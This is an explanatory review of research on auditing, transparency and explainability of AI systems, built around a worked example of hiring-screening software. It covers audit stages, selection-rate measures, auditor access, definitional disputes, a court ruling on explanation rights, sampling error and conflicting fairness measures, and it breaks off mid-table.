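# Research on auditing and explaining AI systems: what it has shown and where it falls short

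## What it means to audit, open up or explain an AI system

Employers, banks, courts and hospitals use software to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, bail or a place on a treatment programme. Much of this software is artificial intelligence in the sense that its makers fitted a model to past data instead of writing the rules themselves. The people it assesses rarely see how it reaches its results, and the organisations that buy it often don't either.

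An audit is an independent assessment of a named system or organisation against stated expectations, meant to inform a judgement about it. Transparency is the availability of information about how a system's makers built it, how it works and how people use it. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a certain output. Any of the three can exist without the others, though policy documents tend to mention them together. For example, a company can commission an audit and keep the result secret, or publish a hundred pages of documentation that no one checks.

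### One hiring system as an example

For example, a company that hires warehouse supervisors might receive 2,000 applications a year and buy a screening system from a software vendor. The vendor has trained a model on records of past applicants and recruiters' decisions about them. The model scores each new application from 0 to 100. The system passes applications that score 65 or more to a recruiter and sends the other applicants a rejection email.

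An audit of this system would name the product and its version, set out a standard (for example, that men and women should pass at similar rates), describe a test against that standard and report the result. A disclosure would describe the system without judging it. Two common formats are the datasheet and the model card, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) lists among the documents that support a company's internal audit. The datasheet would record why the vendor collected its training data, whose applications are in it and how staff cleaned and labelled them. The model card would report how well the model performs in different settings, such as on applications from people with foreign qualifications.

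An explanation concerns one person. A rejected applicant might learn that her score was 61 and that an eighteen-month gap in employment lowered it. That explanation could be accurate and still not reveal that the system rejects women far more often than men, because measuring rejection rates requires data on many applicants. An audit could find that difference without telling the applicant why she was rejected.

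A system's auditability consists of the records, access and design features that make an audit possible. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish it from transparency and explanation. An auditor with good logs and traceable data can assess a model that nobody finds easy to understand. But if the vendor keeps no log of scores, no one can later work out whom the system turned away.

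### The stages of an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, use "audit" only for assessments of a specific target, done for accountability by someone operationally separate from the engineers. A paper that trains a toy hiring model to illustrate a fairness measure does not qualify, because nobody is accountable for a toy model. The target can be a product, the model inside it or the data behind the model. When auditors cannot access a commercial product, a widely used open-source component can sometimes stand in for it.

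Birhane and colleagues describe four stages of an audit, though not every audit includes them all. The first is to identify whom the system might harm and how. The screening system might harm women, older applicants, and disabled people whose work histories have gaps. Auditors may learn of possible harms from applicants' complaints or look for them themselves. Their choice of which harms to examine limits what the audit can find, because an audit that compares only men and women could pass a system that rejects nearly everyone over fifty.

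Then the auditor has to choose a standard, which can be as loose as a published principle that hiring should be "fair" or as exact as a numerical threshold. If the standard is loose, the company and its critics can accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether the system passed.

The next step is to measure, which auditors can do in more than one way. An auditor with the company's records can compare the pass rates of real applicants, but those rates reflect both the effect of the system and differences between the people who applied. Another auditor might submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the first name. This isolates the effect of the name, but the auditor learns little about how many real applicants lose out.

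The last stage is communicating the findings to the vendor's engineers, the employer's lawyers, a regulator or the public, and sometimes advocating a particular remedy. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), for which Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed experts and reviewed 435 audit tools, divides the process more finely, into seven stages. It separates communication from advocacy and adds two stages for collecting evidence, one through channels the company provides and one for auditors who have to gather data from outside.

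The timing of an audit also matters. Before the employer starts using the system, an auditor can test it only on old or invented applications. After a year of use, the auditor can study real results, but by then the employer has already used the system to reject people.

### Measuring a difference between groups

Suppose the 2,000 applicants are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the system passes 500 of the men and 400 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The selection-rate gap (the "demographic parity difference" in technical papers) is the difference between them, 10 percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 40/50, or 0.8.

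The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same system. If the system passed 12% of men and 2% of women, the gap would still be 10 points, but the ratio would fall to 0.17, meaning men would pass at six times the rate of women. If it passed 5% of men and 4% of women, the ratio would be 0.8 again, but the gap would be only one point. An audit report that gives only one figure leaves out something a reader would want to know.

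A ratio of 0.8 is the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, gives the official text. Under that text, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four-fifths generally does not. The text doesn't say how to treat a ratio of exactly four-fifths, as in the example, but the ratio would fall below the threshold if one more woman were rejected.

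The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions. Smaller differences can still amount to adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, while larger ones may not if the numbers are small. If 50% of one group and 40% of another pass, with 1,000 applicants in each, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 100,000 times. A ratio of 0.8 would not rule out adverse impact in that case. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.6, well under the threshold, but the difference is only two people.

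A low ratio also does not establish that the employer has broken the law. Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance with data showing that scores predict job performance. Agencies also look first at the whole hiring process, and they usually will not pursue the screening step on its own if later interviews even out the final hiring rates. An auditor who tests only the software and a regulator who follows the guidelines could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either making an arithmetic error.

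The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact applies to selection tools that use AI. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to withdraw the underlying guidelines, and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December 2026. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not change. Applicants can still sue over a procedure that has a disparate impact, and the employer must still show that the procedure is job-related, but employers lose an agreed method for showing this.

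### Who audits, and with what access

An in-house auditor works for the audited organisation but not on the team that built the system. A contracted auditor comes from another organisation and works under an agreement with the audited one. An outside auditor has no such agreement. For the screening system, these might be the vendor's risk department, a consultancy the vendor hires, and a newspaper that sends in invented applications. The more familiar words "internal" and "external" are ambiguous, since Birhane and colleagues count a hired consultancy as internal and Verma and colleagues count it as external.

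In-house auditors have extensive access and can act before a product goes on sale. However, their findings are rarely shared outside the company, and Verma and colleagues report that the public does not regard these auditors as independent. Contracted auditors may have formal qualifications and answer to professional standards, but the company being audited usually selects and pays them, although a government could do so instead. Outside auditors choose what to audit, often based on the concerns of the people they represent. They struggle to get information and have little protection if the company retaliates or attacks their methods.

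What an auditor can find also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. If the same application scores 70 under the name Adam and 62 under the name Anna, the name made a difference in that case, but the auditor cannot tell from the scores how it did so. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, and so look for the part of the model that reacts to the name. With access to documents and staff, the auditor might learn from emails, logs and interviews things that inspecting the model would not reveal, such as that a manager raised the cut-off from 60 to 65 in March, or that the vendor's sales team recommends the product for jobs on which nobody has tested it.

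Outside auditors often have less than full black-box access. A job applicant, for example, sees only a yes or a no, not the score. Contracted auditors can have much more access. Kun recounts that when Christo Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring company pymetrics in 2020, they worked with its code and its employees helped them understand it. But outsiders don't always have less access than contracted auditors. If a vendor publishes its model's parameters, outsiders have white-box access too. An auditor hired by a vendor's paying client may get only a test account.

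Auditing of this kind descends partly from field experiments on discrimination. Social scientists have long sent matched testers, who differed only in a trait such as ethnicity, to the same landlords or employers and recorded how often the treatment differed. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this method to algorithms in 2014. Their designs ranged from reading the code to having real or simulated users query a system, though they did not expect companies to agree to the code reviews. Within a few years journalists and academics took up the methods that worked from outside the company. The best-known audits examined the COMPAS risk scores that US courts use and, in the Gender Shades study,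 commercial face analysis. Companies meanwhile borrowed in-house auditing from finance, aerospace and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires records and conformity assessments for high-risk systems, including hiring software. More recently auditors have turned to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These audits often examine the organisation as much as its products, including its security, its tests for dangerous abilities and whether it does what its safety policy promises.

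### Kinds of explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. The word also refers to research that studies model internals to gain that understanding. The most direct way to make a system interpretable is to use a model simple enough to read. If the screening system were a table that gave ten points for each year of experience and fifteen for a forklift licence, the rejected applicant could add up her own score.

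For models too large to read, researchers have built tools that produce explanations afterwards. Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For example, the applicant's employment gap took nine points off the average score of 68 and her licence added two, giving her 61. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as a gap of six months instead of eighteen. Both explanations can be accurate about the same model but differ greatly in how useful they are to her. She cannot undo the gap, but a different counterfactual might involve a certificate she could earn by the spring.

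If the screening system runs on a language model, the model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences. These are easy to follow, but they are another output of the model and may not match the computation that produced the score. Researchers who study model internals try to examine that computation directly. They look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as the applicant's sex, and then alter those patterns to see whether the score changes.

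### Accountability

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must justify its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Kun illustrates this with Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced their king to grant in 1215. The king was the actor, and the forum, the body he had to answer to, was a group of 25 elected barons. Any four of them could bring a complaint to him or his chief justice and claim redress, which obliged him to give some account of his conduct. If the barons judged the response inadequate, they could use force against him.

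In the hiring example, the actor has to be the employer or the vendor, because software cannot pay a fine or promise to do better. The forum could be a court, a regulator, the vendor's client or the company's own board. It receives an account, perhaps questions the company about it, and reaches a judgement, for instance that nothing in the job justifies the lower pass rate for women. It can then impose a penalty or demand a change. Kun observes that work on AI accountability focuses on the request for information and the response, and often leaves out the discussion between the two sides. Kun also holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. The sanction is meant more to improve the system in future than to punish the company.

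Audits, disclosures and explanations mainly supply the account. The rejected applicant would be no better off if the vendor published its training data, its model and a flawless audit report, but no regulator had the power to act on them and the employer did not mind. A regulator with ample powers but no account would be guessing. An audit can also make things worse. Birhane and colleagues, as Kun reports, warn of audit washing, in which a company uses a weak audit to look trustworthy, so people who might have asked questions assume someone else already has.

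## Why researchers disagree about transparency, explainability and auditability

A critic who accuses a company of audit washing needs some idea of what a proper audit would be, and researchers have not agreed on one. They also disagree about what "transparency", "explainability" and "auditability" mean. Most work on these disagreements is conceptual analysis, in which an author proposes a definition, works out which cases fall under it and looks for one it classifies wrongly. This method can show that a word has two meanings or that an argument switches from one meaning to another, but not how many people use each meaning or whether a tool built around one of them helps anybody.

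### Explainability and interpretability

Some researchers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) argue that the two words name the same ability, because the dictionary defines interpreting something as explaining its meaning. They observe that data scientists prefer "interpretability", while most policy documents use "explainability". In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues (2024) come close to the same position by defining interpretability as the ability to explain a model to humans in understandable terms.

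Other researchers treat interpretability as one part of explainability. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) define explainability as requiring both interpretability and fidelity. An explanation is interpretable if it is unambiguous and short enough to follow. It has fidelity if it is true to the model and complete enough for someone to compute the output from the input. Suppose the employer in the screening example tells the rejected applicant that she didn't get an interview because of her employment gap, when the model relied mostly on her postcode. That explanation is interpretable but not faithful, so it does not make the system explainable.

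A third group distinguishes interpretability from explainability, though its members draw the line in different places. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, contrasts models that are interpretable in themselves with later explanations of black boxes, and calls the word "explanation" misleading. Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *The Need for Standardised Explainability*, rank the concepts by difficulty. They define interpretability as a user's ability to understand how outputs relate to inputs, and say explainability requires that the user also understand how the model's parameters produce each decision. Beaudouin and colleagues report that some practitioners distinguish the terms by audience, using "interpretability" when an expert understands the whole model and "explainability" when an end user understands one decision.

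These differences can make compatible claims look contradictory. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) write in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that some logic-based techniques are interpretable but hard to explain. Markus and colleagues' definition rules this out, because it counts any intrinsically interpretable model as explainable. But Čyras and colleagues presumably mean that people can read the rules and still struggle to follow how the software gets from them to an answer, and Markus and colleagues have no reason to deny that.

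### Transparency and auditability

"Transparency" has a wider range of meanings. Markus and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it without a separate explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues use the word to mean making information about a system available for scrutiny, even in a raw form that few people could follow, and they treat explainability as one part of transparency. They note that Waltl and Vogl (2018) do the reverse and treat transparency as a part of explainability. The European Commission uses "transparency" to cover explainability, traceability and communication with the people concerned.

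A vendor that published its code, its training data and every parameter of a large neural network would be fully transparent if transparency means access, but not at all if it means that people can understand the model. The choice of definition also affects whether transparency can be measured objectively. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, argue that it can be, and that interpretability and explainability cannot. That is plausible for access, since an auditor can check whether the vendor has released its data. But if transparency means that people can understand the model, it is as subjective as the other two.

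In *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) found that definitions of transparency and accountability vary across research on auditing AI. They reviewed 93 studies with a sustained discussion of ethical principles, which they found by searching four databases for work published before March 2022 and following up references. They sorted the definitions of transparency into six groups. One definition refers to the demographic make-up of training data, another to how far the model is understandable by itself, and another to the availability of information "without loss, noise, delay, or distortion". Some authors defined accountability as being answerable for a system and its effects. One study defined it as reporting how well a system performs on different demographic groups and working to close the gaps, which a company could do without answering to anyone.

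Researchers also disagree about whether auditability is a property of a model or of the organisation using it. Benchekroun and colleagues call a model auditable if an auditor can get answers to questions about it, such as whether it has bugs or unintended biases. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) prefer the term "reviewability", which Verma and colleagues describe as established processes for documentation and access to logs that show how an organisation used the system. The approach comes from administrative law, where courts review officials' decisions. Suppose a manager at the employer raised the cut-off from 60 to 65 and kept no record. The vendor's model would still be auditable in the first sense, because an auditor could get answers to any question about how it scores applications. But the system would not be reviewable, because no auditor could establish which applicants the change had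 excluded.

The disagreement about how auditability relates to the other concepts is less serious. The European Commission's expert group on AI treated auditability as part of accountability in its 2019 guidelines, and Beaudouin and colleagues say that transparency contributes to auditability, which in turn contributes to accountability. Verma and colleagues treat auditability as separate from transparency, but they also call transparency a critical contributor to it. The two positions are compatible because transparency can contribute to auditability without being necessary for it.

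### What counts as an audit

Birhane and colleagues use a definition that requires auditors to be separate from the engineers but sets no minimum level of access. Any auditor with a contract counts as internal, including the "independent" auditors that very large online platforms must hire under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats access as central to auditing. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work in which auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its products and conduct against applicable standards. The auditors must have deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. Verifying means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluating means measuring or analysing properties of a system or organisation. The paper uses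 "assessment" for either activity, including the many cases that do not qualify as audits.

Their definition covers only developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so it would normally exclude a vendor of screening software. The table applies the definition's conditions to the hiring example by analogy.

| Exercise | Birhane and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
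| A newspaper submits paired invented applications to see whether the system treats women worse | External audit | Third-party assessment, not an audit |
| A consultancy hired by the vendor checks for the same problem using code, logs and staff interviews | Internal audit | Audit, if the consultancy is genuinely independent |
| A consultancy hired by the vendor checks its published documents against a fairness standard | Internal audit | Third-party assessment, not an audit |
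| The vendor's risk department tests the system using code and logs | Internal audit | Self-assessment, not an audit |

Each definition has a drawback. If an audit requires deep access, a company can prevent one by refusing to let anyone in, and the newspaper's findings may carry less weight because they are not called an audit. If access does not matter, a consultancy that has read only the vendor's brochures can truthfully say that it has audited the product. Brundage and colleagues defend the access requirement by arguing that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. These are good reasons to trust some assessments more than others, but they do not settle what to call the rest, and Brundage and colleagues accept that assessments without special access have value.

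The two papers disagree less about the Digital Services Act than their vocabulary suggests. A platform's auditor can be "internal" because it has a contract with the platform and "independent" because the platform does not influence its conclusions. The practical question is whether being paid by the audited company affects an auditor's judgement. Because of this risk, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and call for other ways of paying them.

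Calling an audit independent does not specify whom it should help. Laine and colleagues quote the Institute of Internal Auditors, which describes internal auditing as an independent activity meant to "add value and improve an organization's operations". An auditor could meet that description by giving the board private advice, which would do little for a rejected applicant. Laine and colleagues also describe internal auditing as work that uses information from inside the system, whether or not the auditor is an employee, but they count hired auditors as external. A consultancy hired to read a client's code is therefore internal by the first criterion and external by the second.

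### Where the disagreement comes from

Researchers disagree partly because explanations serve different audiences. In Beaudouin and colleagues' example of a partly autonomous car, engineers investigating a crash need a detailed record of every part of its decision-making, while the driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead. Čyras and colleagues also define explainability relative to an audience, starting from what the recipient will do with the explanation. In the hiring case, the applicant may want grounds for a challenge, while an engineer wants to find a fault. Differences between academic fields explain less of the disagreement, since Madsen, Markus, Rudin and Čyras all write about technical methods but still use the terms differently.

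*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that "interpretability" names several distinct ideas. Researchers want it because they hope it will bring trust, clues about causes, reliable performance in new settings, useful information for human decision-makers, or fairness. Lipton argues that people generally ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to promote productivity, ethics and legality, but engineers typically cannot train a model directly for ethics or legality.

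Researchers use the word "interpretability" for different properties, just as they want it for different reasons. Lipton separates three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. A linear model that scores applications by counting 4,000 different words could be decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but it would not be simulatable, because the calculation is too long for a recruiter to work through. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not, since a small network may be easier to understand than a huge linear model or a very deep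 decision tree.

Even a parameter with an obvious meaning can be misleading, because its value can depend on which other features the model includes. Lipton points out that a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, the weight a hiring model gives to an employment gap could change sign if the vendor added a feature for parental leave.

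Lipton's strongest argument is a counterexample based on human decision-makers, whom researchers sometimes describe as interpretable because they can explain their actions. Nobody can trace a decision through a brain, so people have none of the three forms of transparency. The reasons they give afterwards must therefore provide a different kind of interpretability, which Lipton calls post-hoc. A claim about one kind, such as "doctors need interpretable models", can't be applied to the other without further argument. This reasoning needs no experiment to support it, but it doesn't show that either kind is useful.

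In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that researchers need the concept of interpretability in many of the cases where they invoke it. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures them. Krishnan also argues that researchers treat interpretability as the problem to be solved, when it is often one means to a further end, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and there may be other ways to reach that end. For example, an employer worried about discrimination can compare the pass rates of men and women without understanding the model.

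The first part is weaker, because researchers can make a vague word precise. Markus and colleagues do this by breaking interpretability and fidelity into narrower properties, and Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list clarifying the concept as one of four tasks for philosophers. The second part is harder to answer. Markus and colleagues themselves accept that a model can be fair, private or robust without being explainable, and that an explanation cannot guarantee any of these. Rozario and Čevora similarly point out that patients trust drugs that have passed rigorous trials, even when nobody knows how the drugs work.

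Still, testing can miss things that a readable model would reveal. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower predicted risk of death if they also had asthma. The prediction was accurate, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less care. The prediction would have passed a test on similar past records, but a doctor who could read the model would probably have questioned it. A trial on new patients might also have exposed the problem, but it could have harmed them. Krishnan's argument therefore works best where people can state the goal in advance and measure it directly, as with pass rates, and less well where they do not yet know what to test for.

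The accounting scholar Michael Power offers an explanation that applies more to auditing than to interpretability. Verma and colleagues report that Power (1996) described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Auditors and the organisations they check must agree on what counts as acceptable evidence, and the organisations then change to produce it. According to the London School of Economics, where Power teaches, his research found that organisations were adopting quantitative performance measures so that auditors could inspect them. In *The Audit Society*, Power argues that there is a tension between what people expect of audits and what audits can deliver. A later article, *Modelling the Micro-Foundations of the Audit Society*, argues that the audit trail also makes staff inclined to keep producing auditable accounts.

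If Power is right, auditability is partly a result of auditing. If auditors ask the employer for pass rates by sex every year, the employer will start to record them, and the system will become auditable for sex discrimination. But if nobody asks about disability, the employer may never record pass rates by disability, and a later auditor could wrongly conclude that the technology makes that test impossible. This helps explain why definitions of auditability differ, since each reflects the evidence that a particular kind of auditor is used to receiving. However, Power developed the theory by studying other kinds of audit, and applying it to AI is an analogy. Researchers could test whether it holds for AI by comparing what companies log before and after an audit requirement takes effect.

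*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) offers a philosophical explanation. People who argue over whether a picture was painted in oils usually agree on what "painted in oils" means. If they argue over whether it is a work of art, they may disagree about the concept itself, and then examining the picture further won't settle the argument. Gallie held that such concepts express a value judgement and are internally complex, with parts that people can weigh differently. People who use such a concept know that others contest their use of it. They also all accept the authority of an original exemplar, and competing over its legacy may improve the concept.

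"Audit" meets several of these conditions. It is a complex idea, and calling something an audit usually gives it credit. But the people who use the word do not seem to share an exemplar. AI auditing grew out of both field experiments on discrimination and financial auditing, and Birhane and colleagues add that some audits of language models follow security testing. Someone who thinks of matched testers visiting landlords and someone who thinks of accountants checking a company's books may be using one word for two activities. If so, they have no deep disagreement once each says which activity they mean. "Interpretability" fits Gallie's account even less well. Beaudouin and colleagues describe the differences between their definitions and other people's as unimportant, whereas people who argue about art or democracy usually think their differences matter.

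Interests also play a part. A vendor gains if a light check counts as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models or build tools for doing so. The access condition reserves the word "audit" for work that such organisations are well placed to do. Birhane and three of the four co-authors were affiliated with universities, and Birhane and Deborah Raji were also affiliated with the Mozilla Foundation. Their broader definition allows academics and campaigners to count as auditors. But researchers do not always take the position that suits their interests. Birhane and colleagues also count work by a company's own staff as auditing. Rozario and Čevora work for a consultancy that often gives its clients explainability analyses, yet they advise end users to rely on validation instead. An author's interest is a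 reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

### How a court settled one meaning

Courts have to decide cases even when researchers disagree about terms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Laine and colleagues found that some authors connect this phrase with a "right to explanation". In 2016, Lipton wrote that it was still unclear what form such an explanation would take or how anyone could prove it correct.

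The EU Court of Justice partly settled what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

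The Court asked for an explanation that a lay person can understand and that describes what the company actually did. In the researchers' terms, it rejected transparency in the sense of handing over raw information, and its standard resembles Markus and colleagues' pairing of interpretability with fidelity. The Court's reason was that people need to understand an automated decision in order to contest it. This limits Krishnan's argument, because a customer cannot use average error rates to dispute a single refusal.

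The customer still cannot check whether the explanation is accurate. The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The customer and the authority may therefore receive different information about the same decision. The ruling interprets only one right in one law, so it does not establish what a safety auditor needs to see or what "transparency" means in the EU's AI Act.

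### One definition or several

The lack of common definitions causes practical problems. Markus and colleagues decided against a systematic review of explainable AI because they thought inconsistent terminology ruled out a focused search. Laine and colleagues call for systematic definitions and, eventually, common metrics. Benchekroun and colleagues say there is no standard way to measure how explainable a model is, so the assessment depends on human opinion. An employer choosing between two screening products that both claim to be "audited" cannot compare them on that word alone.

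Beaudouin and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the right explanation depends on who receives it, how much harm the system could do, what the law requires and what the explanation costs. One standard for every purpose could give the driver too much detail and the crash investigator too little. A standard could also focus attention on whatever is easiest to record, as Power's work would suggest. Fairness is a discouraging precedent. Measures of it conflict, and Laine and colleagues report that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the search for a single definition "a wild goose chase".

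Standardising what auditors report would probably help more than standardising the word "audit". If a report names the system and version tested, the standard used, the access granted and who paid for the work, readers can decide whether to call it an audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose reports with a standard structure that covers scope, reasoning and a graded level of assurance. This approach would not suit a legislator, who has to write one definition into a statute, but a legislator could still define the required access and independence separately.

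Many disputes about definitions are only verbal. A simple test is to replace the disputed word with what each side means by it and see whether they still disagree. Beaudouin and colleagues can accept everything Waltl and Vogl say about how explainability relates to transparency once both groups have defined their terms. Most arguments over whether explainability and interpretability are synonyms are also verbal.

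Other choices of definition also change a study's results. Laine and colleagues reported that just over half of the 93 studies they reviewed discussed transparency. They counted a study if it used any of several terms in connection with AI auditing, including "explainability", "interpretability" and "disclosure". With a narrower definition, the share would have been the same or lower. Their search also required the word "auditing", so they could miss a relevant study described as an evaluation, unless they found it through another paper's references.

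Birhane and colleagues found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. They judged papers by content rather than by whether they used the word "audit", which many audit studies do not. Their title search of one large computing library returned 39 papers for "audit" and 404 for "fairness", before they read the abstracts to see which qualified. Brundage and colleagues require an audit to have deep access to non-public information, which would exclude any study that relied only on public data or a system's outputs. Birhane and colleagues' finding that only some audits lead to accountability applies to the broader group, and the proportion could be quite different among audits with privileged access.

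The definition of explainability also affects what researchers can conclude from an experiment. Suppose they show recruiters a short explanation of each score, and the recruiters find it easy to understand. That result is enough to call the tool explainable if the term means only that people can understand the explanation. If the explanation must also accurately reflect the model, the researchers still have to compare it with what the model actually does.

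## What can be proved about black-box tests and explanations

Mathematics can partly answer how well a test or an explanation matches a model. Statisticians can calculate how far a measured gap might be from the true one. Computer scientists have proved that some fairness measures cannot all be satisfied at once, and that some popular explanations do not support the conclusions people draw from them. A proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, but it covers all of those, including ones nobody has built yet.

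### Sampling error

In the running example, the screening system passed 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The 10-point gap is an exact description of that year's applicants. But an auditor usually wants to know how the system treats applicants in general, including next year's, or has records for only some of the people who applied. Different applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one random sample to another:

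standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured gap.

Suppose the auditor has records for only 100 men and 100 women, and the rates are again 50% and 40%. The standard error is √(0.0025 + 0.0024), or 7 percentage points, so the interval is 10 points plus or minus 13.7. The true gap could be 23 points, or women could pass slightly more often than men. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the interval is 10 points plus or minus 4.3, which lies well above zero. Ten times as much data makes the interval about three times narrower because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

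An auditor can use the same formula to plan a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 50% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs nearly 400 applicants in each group. For a gap between 50% and 45%, the number rises to about 1,560. When the groups differ in size, the margin depends mostly on the smaller one. If the 2,000 applicants were 1,900 men and 100 women, the margin would be 9.9 points instead of 4.3, and adding more men would hardly reduce it.

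Samples shrink quickly when an auditor looks at people who belong to several groups at once, such as disabled women over fifty. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and two disability categories make 80 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average 25 in each. An auditor who tests all 80 at the 5% level should also expect about four false alarms, even if the system treats every group alike.

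Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be for a test to be useful. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for the difference to be statistically significant. If the system rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Under such a system, ten people chosen at random would all be rejected about 35% of the time, so ten rejections out of ten are weak evidence that the system treats the group differently.

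A fixed threshold, such as a maximum gap of 20 points, treats a group of ten like a group of 10,000. Some researchers instead multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. This avoids flagging tiny groups, but as Ferrara and colleagues point out, it can hide severe unfairness to a small group. They prefer a significance test that adapts to the group's size. It uses the standard-error method when there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian calculation when there are fewer.

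No test can recover information that the sample doesn't contain. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a planted gap of 15 points could be certified statistically in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends reporting a group without a significant result as unresolved rather than as fairly treated. An auditor could then collect more data or combine similar groups. If neither is possible, the paper suggests using other evidence, such as which features the system uses and the company's documents about its practice. An auditor with only black-box access would not have most of that evidence.

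### Fairness measures that conflict

An auditor with plenty of data still has to decide which rates to compare. The selection-rate gap does not measure whether the system's decisions were right. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 men and 400 of the 1,000 women are suitable, meaning they would do the job well. The share of a group that is suitable is its base rate, here 50% for men and 40% for women.

With that information the auditor could compare three other rates. The predictive value is the share of passed applicants who are suitable. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the system rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it passes. Each is arguably a measure of fairness. A recruiter may want men and women who pass to be equally likely to be suitable, while a suitable woman wants the same chance of passing as a suitable man.

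Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these rates are tied together within any group:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value] × (1 − false negative rate)

The identity comes from counting people. If the false negative rate for men is 40%, the system passes 300 of the 500 suitable men. If the predictive value is 60%, those 300 make up 60% of the men who pass, so 200 of the 500 unsuitable men must pass as well, a false positive rate of 40%. With the same predictive value and false negative rate for women, 240 suitable women and 160 of the 600 unsuitable women pass, a false positive rate of 27%.

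When the base rates differ, all three rates can be the same for men and women only if the system never passes an unsuitable applicant. The table compares the men with three possible results for the women.

| | Men | Women, with equal predictive value and false negative rate | Women, with equal false positive and false negative rates | Women, with equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 500 | 400 | 480 | 500 |
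| Suitable applicants who pass | 300 | 240 | 240 | 280 |
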